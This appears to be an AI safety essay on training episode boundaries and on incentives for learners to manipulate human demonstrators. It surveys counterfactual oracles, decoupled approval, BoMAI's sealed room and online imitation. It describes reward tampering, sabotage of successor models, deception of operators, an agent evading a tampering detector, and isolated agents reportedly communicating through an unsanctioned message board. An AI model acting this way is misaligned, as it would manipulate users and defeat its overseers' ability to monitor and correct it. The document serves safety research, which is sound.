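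A fixed rotation prevents a machine from returning early to the same analyst, whereas under random assignment a machine in a pool of ten has a 61 percent chance of meeting the same analyst again within nine weeks. But a fixed rotation also lets a machine that can plan predict exactly when it will return, and each machine is followed by the same successor every time.

### Helping and harming the successor

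When learners swap demonstrators, one learner's investment benefits another, and learners might come to reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents in a rotation average 0 if all cooperate and −0.5 if all defect, so they would gain as a group from investing.

Under Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, altruism spreads when r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more alike they are than two random members of the population. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. The robots foraged in groups of eight and could either keep the reward for a food item or share it among the other seven. Over 500 generations, sharing spread whenever r exceeded c/b. It almost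 disappeared among unrelated robots, even when c was only a hundredth of b.

For the prisoner's dilemma, c/b is one half. When the outer loop copies learners, they all become more alike, but this doesn't raise r unless a learner resembles its successor more than it resembles its other rivals. Selection alone therefore gives little reason to expect swapped learners to cooperate, as long as copies don't end up next to each other in the rotation. Random assignment would break up clusters of copies.

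Learners that can reason might cooperate without being selected to do so. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. Full cooperation started between 60 and 80 percent. Their written reasoning suggested that they cooperated largely out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice.

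The effect was unreliable in the other three models. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of cases at 80 percent similarity but never at higher similarity. Cooperation was also much harder in a game with more than two players, which is closer to a rotation. Kundu and colleagues only prompted the models, whereas training on single episodes would discourage such cooperation. Still, learners in population-based training are often near-copies of one another, and a capable model might work that out.

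A learner could also improve its rank by making its successor's task harder. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (Mullon, Peña and Lehmann, 2024) models organisms that alter an environment which others inherit. Selection can favour harming later occupants, even at some loss to the organism itself, if its own descendants mostly live elsewhere. Swapping creates a similar situation, since a rival inherits the demonstrator that the learner leaves.

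Suppose a machine could make its analyst so erratic that the next machine loses one more bit, at the expense of 0.1 bits of extra loss for itself. With ten machines, this lowers the average performance of its nine rivals by about 0.11 bits, slightly more than the machine gave up. With a hundred machines, the average falls by only 0.01 bits and the sabotage isn't worthwhile. The unit tests couldn't have detected this behaviour, because in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is both the best immediate move and the one that hurts the successor.

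### Copies of one model

All of this assumes that the learners are separate models, but a company would more often train one model and run many copies of it. Rotating those copies among the analysts does not help, because the copy that benefits from an oversimplified report is the same model as the copy that wrote it.

Suppose ten Q-learning agents in ten copies of the prisoner's dilemma all act on the same two Q-values and all update them. While cooperation has the higher value, nearly every agent cooperates, so nearly every cooperative move follows another agent's cooperative move and receives the extra point. Sharing Q-values therefore brings back the misleading average that swapping removed for separate learners.

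Moving learners between demonstrators doesn't affect single-episode gradient updates, which leave out a learner's effect on the person regardless of who meets that person next. The danger comes from comparing whole models. If one version of a model advises a hundred analysts and another version advises a different hundred, the first version still gets all the benefit of its influence on its analysts, however often its copies swap analysts within that group.

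This is close to the arrangement in Waibel and colleagues' experiment where each group of eight clones competed with 199 others, and the robots evolved to share. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast for pairs. Robots without memory that always met a clone of themselves evolved to help often. Robots that met random partners helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

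To keep a version from gaining an advantage through its influence on users, the company would have to move people between the versions it is comparing. In a week-long live test, for instance, it could reassign every user to a version at random each day. Each version would then receive users affected by all the others about equally. But the test could no longer detect slow harm. A version that wore its users out over a month would look as good as one that didn't, because the tired users would be spread across all the versions.

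### When the whole pool changes

Google has used daily reassignment for the opposite purpose, to measure how its advertisements change people. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes keeping one group of users on a changed search page for months. Each day, Google also draws a second group from a large pool of users who normally see the standard page, and shows them the changed page. Both groups see the same page that day, so any difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw before.

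Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users who stayed on one version gradually became more or less willing to click, depending on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Short tests would have missed this change in behavior and could have suggested that showing more advertisements brings in more money. Because of the finding, Google cut the number of advertisements on mobile search by about half over two years.

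The reassigned users were a good baseline because the standard page had shaped their longer-term habits. A pool of demonstrators works the same way. Swapping prevents any one machine from having much influence over a particular analyst, but it doesn't reduce the influence of what all the machines have in common. If every machine in the pool overstates the value of the same method, perhaps because they learned from the same data, every analyst drifts towards it. No unaffected group is left to compare them with, and each machine's loss falls whichever analyst it is moved to.

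The assumption that the copies are separate also fails when demonstrators talk to each other. At a firm, a habit that one analyst picks up from a learner can spread to colleagues before the learner works with them. If the change spread to every analyst, the learner would benefit from it whichever one it met next. Much of what an advanced system might influence, such as a market or a profession's idea of good practice, exists only once, so moving a learner between demonstrators can't give it one that it hasn't already influenced.

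A company could adapt Hohnhold and colleagues' design to check whether swapping is needed. It would leave some analysts with one machine and rotate the rest. After a few months, a new predictor trained on neither group would forecast the work of both. If the analysts who had stayed with one machine were easier to predict, that machine had probably narrowed them. The old machine couldn't be used for the forecast, because it was trained on its own analysts and would predict them better even if it hadn't narrowed them. The test would also need a pool whose other machines weren't narrowing people in the same way.

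### Losing familiarity with one person

A rotation gives up that better knowledge. Suppose each analyst uses a favourite method 70 percent of the time and the other three 10 percent each, and that each of the four methods is the favourite of a quarter of the pool. A machine that has learned its analyst's habits loses 1.36 bits a week. A newcomer that has only the pool's average to go on has to assign each method a probability of 25 percent, and loses 2 bits. The difference of 0.64 bits is about fifty times the reduction in loss from slight exaggeration in the earlier example.

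The company could avoid most of this loss by keeping a record of each analyst's past work and making it available to whichever machine is assigned to that analyst. The machine would then have information about the analyst without any guarantee of working with them in later weeks. The recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulation had no such record. They received only the current user's type, with no indication of which audience they had just joined, so the experiment may make swapping look worse than it would with a record.

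The record doesn't help when each model is trained for one person. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's phone screenshots, and most of what such a model learns about its user is stored in its weights. Moving it to a stranger's phone would waste that training, and sharing the screenshots so that other people's models could take over would expose a month of the user's private life.

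## Keeping episodes apart in practice

When moving learners isn't practical, designers can separate episodes by controlling what the learner trains on, who sees its answers, or which of its outputs are scored.

### Recording first, training afterwards

The simplest method is to finish recording the demonstrator before the learner exists. The online post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a group of people living in a house with a computer that shows them images, videos and audio files and records what they type in response. A model learns to respond as they would, and the developers freeze it once it is good enough.

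Since the learner can't alter the recordings, premises 1, 2 and 4 no longer matter during training, but premise 3, which is about the trained model's own aims, still does.

The protection assumes that no earlier machine has shaped the person. If a programmer has used a suggestion tool for two years, a recording of their work contains that tool's influence, although the new learner can't add to it.

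Freezing the model also doesn't stop it from influencing the people who use it. In the earlier example of repeated retraining, the first model alone caused four of the five points of change in the analyst's use of method A.

The main drawback is that recordings go out of date. Suppose that when the recordings were made, the analyst used two methods 30 percent of the time each and the other two 20 percent each, and that the two pairs have since swapped frequencies. A frozen model now loses 0.117 bits a week more than an up-to-date one. That is about nine times the loss that the slight exaggeration in the earlier example avoided the following week, so a company has a strong reason to resume training on fresh data.

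### Scoring only the answers nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep training on new data. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed that theirs was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* learns only from answers that nobody reads. Applied to the analyst, the procedure is:

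1. The machine writes its weekly report, and the system stores it out of sight.
2. The system makes a random draw. With a small probability, the week becomes an *erasure*.
3. In an erasure week, the analyst works without the report. A program then compares the report with what the analyst did, and the machine learns from the result.
4. In any other week, the machine's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then does the analyst read the report.

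In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure week and 0 otherwise, o is the machine's answer, F is what actually happens, and S is a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, which is a prediction of what the analyst would do without seeing the report.

Dai restated the design as ordinary supervised learning on a random selection of episodes. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the post's author thought that people could not supply the labels, because the oracle would then have a reason to manipulate those people. Dai replied that they could if they saw only the question and not the oracle's answer. An oracle trained this way learns to imitate the people who supply its labels.

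The design preserves premise 4, that changing the demonstrator benefits the machine only in later episodes. In an erasure week, the analyst has no displayed favourite to follow, so the machine gains nothing from having picked one.

Erasure does much less to prevent investment, where the machine accepts a loss now to reduce later losses. Suppose one week in ten is an erasure, and the machine oversimplifies in the first of ten weeks. The extra bit of loss counts only if that week is an erasure, so the expected increase in loss is 0.1 bits. With 90 percent probability, the analyst reads the report and drops two methods, which then reduces the loss by one bit in each later erasure week. The expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81 bits. Erasure shrinks the increase and the reduction by nearly the same factor, so a machine trained on the ten-week total would still oversimplify.

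Dai's version requires that the oracle have no causal influence on the labels. Labels from a returning analyst don't meet this condition even in an erasure week, because the analyst has read the reports from other weeks. The design therefore still relies on premises 1 to 3.

### What the hidden answers cost

Every label costs the analyst a week without help:

| Share of weeks that are erasures | Labels a year from one analyst | Time to collect 100 labels | Labels a year from 1,000 analysts |
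|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 192 years | 520 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 19 years | 5,200 |
| 50% | 26 | 4 years | 26,000 |

A company with many users could do this easily, but a model of one person would learn very slowly unless that person made many decisions a day.

Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends a similar practice for supervised learning in general, labelling a small random subset of real cases chosen after the learner has acted. If the learner can't predict which cases will be chosen, its behaviour in training can't differ noticeably from its behaviour in use. If the erasures instead came every tenth week, a machine could be accurate in those weeks and write anything in the others. Christiano considers the full procedure more than most current systems need.

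The reports that people do read are also less accurate, because they describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For example, it publicly predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the prediction, and the company earned 7.8. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5.

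Two machines that advise the same person can undo the protection. If each independently hides a random one in ten of its reports, the analyst still reads the second machine's report in 90 percent of the weeks used to train the first. The analyst works without any advice in only 1 percent of weeks. A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that separate oracles could learn from each other's influence and eventually make manipulative predictions, unless their owners coordinated the random draws.

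*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning. Users would always get an answer, but the oracle would need a good model of what people do when they don't read one.

### Feedback on an action not taken

A system trained on approval has a related problem, because its actions can affect the person or equipment that scores them. To separate the action taken from the action scored, the agent in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the update uses only that answer. The discount factor is zero, so the supervisor has to account for long-term consequences when giving approval.

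Suppose an agent can either write an honest report or press a button. The supervisor rates the report 1 and the button press 0, but pressing the button also adds 10 to the score the system records. The agent does each half the time.

| Action the agent asks about | Score if it wrote the report | Score if it pressed the button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

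Under ordinary training, pressing would score 10 points and the honest report would score 1. Here the extra 10 points go equally to both queries, so the honest report stays one point ahead. In Krueger's policy gradient agents, the reward inherited from an earlier move cancelled in the same way.

Decoupling therefore protects premise 4, and also protects premise 1 against tampering whose effects last into later steps. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato's team consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise approval only for themselves. If pressing the button raised only the score for pressing, queries about pressing it would average 5 points and queries about the report only 1.

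A persuasive recommendation works like this second button because it makes the analyst fonder of the recommended method but not of the other three. Decoupling would still help if the agent rarely made such recommendations. In the button example, an agent that pressed with probability *p* would receive an average score of 10*p* for pressing, so the honest report would score higher as long as *p* was below 10 percent.

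*Open Problems with Myopia* argues more generally that decoupling can't be perfect, because a supervisor has to hear about an action to judge it, and hearing about it already influences the supervisor.

Uesato's team tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its score by moving the blocks. Tampering here means that the recorded feedback differs substantially from the true feedback at some point in the episode.

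| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, which it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

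The agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but they didn't set up opportunities to tamper later. The argument for single-episode objectives predicts this behaviour. However, the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of single-episode objectives, because the approval signal also contained more information than the reward. The signal came from a network already trained on the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about human supervisors.

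The decoupled Q-learner needed a correction for how often it asked about each action. Without it, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent, and Uesato et al. describe a case where the uncorrected algorithm converges to tampering. A zero discount factor was not enough by itself, as with Krueger's Q-learners.

Imitators did well in the same world when their labels were secure. One learned only from situations the demonstrator had reached, while another chose its own actions during training and received the demonstrator's choices as labels. Both tampered in 8 percent of episodes and averaged a return of 14.0, so choosing its own actions during training brought the learner no benefit in this task. Uesato and colleagues say that cases where an agent's actions can influence the demonstrator are left to future work.

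Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because they have to imagine the results of actions that the agent never takes instead of judging results they can see.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a physical episode boundary. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the remaining steps of the episode receive a reward of zero before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator comes in and locks the door again.

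BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all of that reward is final, so gaining power outside the room can't increase the reward.

The operator still remembers the agent's advice after leaving the room, though, and may act on it. By the time the operator returns, both the operator and the outside world have changed. The rewards in the next episode can therefore depend on what the agent said in this one, and a sufficiently capable agent would know that. Cohen and colleagues' argument allows for this. The agent does not exploit the connection, because its plan gives no weight to the next episode. The room thus protects premise 4 against influence that has to pass through the outside world, but it doesn't reset the operator, and an objective covering several episodes would bring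 back the incentive to exploit the connection.

The room also does not protect the operator during the episode. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent benefits from an answer that seems correct to the operator, even if it is wrong. They think people could discover such deceptions and correct them over later episodes, because the deceptions would not be catastrophic. The agent also loses all its remaining reward if the operator leaves early, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside until the time limit.

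Premise 3 is less of a problem here than for a neural network, because the designers write the agent's objective directly into its planning. But the agent has to learn what determines its reward. It might come to believe that the reward is whatever number a memory cell in the computer holds, even if someone tampers with the cell after the episode ends. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the tampering.

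To prevent this, BoMAI starts out favouring models of the world that use little memory during an episode. It gives a model that needs ℓ cells of memory an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If that is true of every sufficiently accurate model, designers can make β small enough to bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models arbitrarily close to 1.

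The evidence for the memory assumption is preliminary. Cohen and colleagues examined ten successful programs for simulated control tasks and found that those for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. The guarantee also covers only the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about the agent's earlier behaviour.

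BoMAI needs far more computing power than any real computer has, because it has to simulate the whole world under many different hypotheses, but the proposed room could be built. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in a vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room.

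### An imitator that never starts over

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop episodes. They note that all earlier formal work on imitation assumed environments that restart, which for a driving program would mean getting a new car after every crash. Their example of a task without restarts is a sales representative writing to clients, because a relationship with a client can't be reset.

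The imitator keeps a large set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. A model counts as a top model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all the likelier ones. The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it.

Suppose the imitator has two top models of the analyst. One gives the four methods probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the other gives 30, 40, 10 and 20 percent. The imitator chooses each method with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 30, 30, 10 and 10 percent and add up to 80. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, it asks the analyst to choose. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

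Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time, though they may never stop. If *w* is the imitator's initial probability for the true model of the demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − α/*w* the true model always stays among the top models. In that case, any event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout is also unlikely when the imitator acts.

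The proof assumes that the true model is among those the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a person. It also assumes that the setting is *fair*, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

A demonstrator whose habits change with experience can satisfy both assumptions, because the models can depend on the whole history. But fairness rules out much of the influence discussed so far. An analyst who trusts a recommendation because it came from a machine violates fairness, and so does a driver whose sense of direction fades because the assistant navigates. Both people would have developed differently if they had made the same choices themselves.

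Within those limits, the safety argument for the imitator depends little on the four premises. The imitator doesn't search for actions that lower its future loss, and nothing selects it for having made someone predictable. For a neural network that approximated the imitator, the argument would depend on premise 3 again, because training could give the network other aims.

The guarantee is too loose to use as a safety margin. If an analyst uses four methods equally often, the chance that they use only two of them for a whole year is about one in 750 trillion. Even for an event this unlikely, with *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the theorem gives no useful limit on its probability under the imitator. The limit becomes useful only for events whose odds under the analyst are one in a number with more than a million digits.

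The method did much better in a toy simulation than the theorem guarantees. An imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, roughly 4 percent of the steps when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. However, the starting models included a correct one, and the demonstrator's habits never changed.

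The demonstrator also has to remain available indefinitely. A practical version would query the demonstrator mainly when its models disagreed, so it could miss a change in the person that none of the models had predicted.

### What current systems carry over

Current products often connect episodes on purpose. Assistants such as ChatGPT can carry information about a user between conversations, and the phone predictor that Shaikh and colleagues released in 2026 never clears its memory. Memory lets a machine recognise a returning person and estimate how its earlier answers affected them. It can also defeat a counterfactual oracle, because an assistant that keeps a report nobody was supposed to see may repeat it later.

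When the learner is updated live, recordings stay independent of it for less time. Cursor's update cycle takes two hours, so the programmers who supply the data may have used the previous version that same morning. If Cursor withheld suggestions for only 1 percent of its 400 million daily requests, it would get about 4 million unassisted examples a day, though from programmers who had seen suggestions the rest of the time.

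Agents that share files or tools can also pass information between episodes that run at the same time. Separate workspaces do not guarantee isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, reports that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Even an innocent shared file matters for an imitator if one copy writes advice in it that another copy later shows to the same person.

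### Checking a training pipeline

A developer who wants to rely on episode boundaries could run these checks:

1. **Credit.** Replay a stretch of training, change only the loss of a later episode, and see whether the update for an earlier output changes. It shouldn't. A Q-learner could pass this check and still learn to invest, so the developer should also run Krueger's unit tests on the learning rule.
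2. **Selection.** List every comparison that decides which settings, checkpoints or versions survive, including live tests. Then compare the same candidates on recordings of people whom none of them has advised. If the ranking changes, influence on users is one possible reason.
3. **Labels.** Store with each demonstration the model versions that the person had used beforehand, and whether they saw an answer to the problem before solving it.
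4. **Leaks.** Put a unique random string in one episode's output and search for it in the inputs of later and parallel episodes, including memories, caches, shared files and tool logs.
5. **Resets.** Write down whether each reset restores the machine, the environment or the person's reliance. Restarting a program can restore the first two.

Using the results to decide whether to release a model is safer than training on them. Uesato's team penalised one agent whenever a trained detector flagged possible tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed, and it tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

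Logs don't record what the demonstrator remembers, so the developer needs to test for it separately. The developer could give returning demonstrators a few problems to solve without the machine, before they first use it and at intervals afterwards, and give the same problems to similar people who never use it. The variety of their methods matters as well as the quality of their answers. If an analyst who used to be equally likely to use any of four methods solved ten such problems with only two of them, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 0.6 percent. Detecting smaller changes would take many more problems or people.

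Repeating the test after the analyst has spent a month away from the machine would show whether the old habits come back. If they do, a long enough break might reset the analyst. If they don't, the next session starts with a changed analyst, even if the developer has wiped the machine completely.
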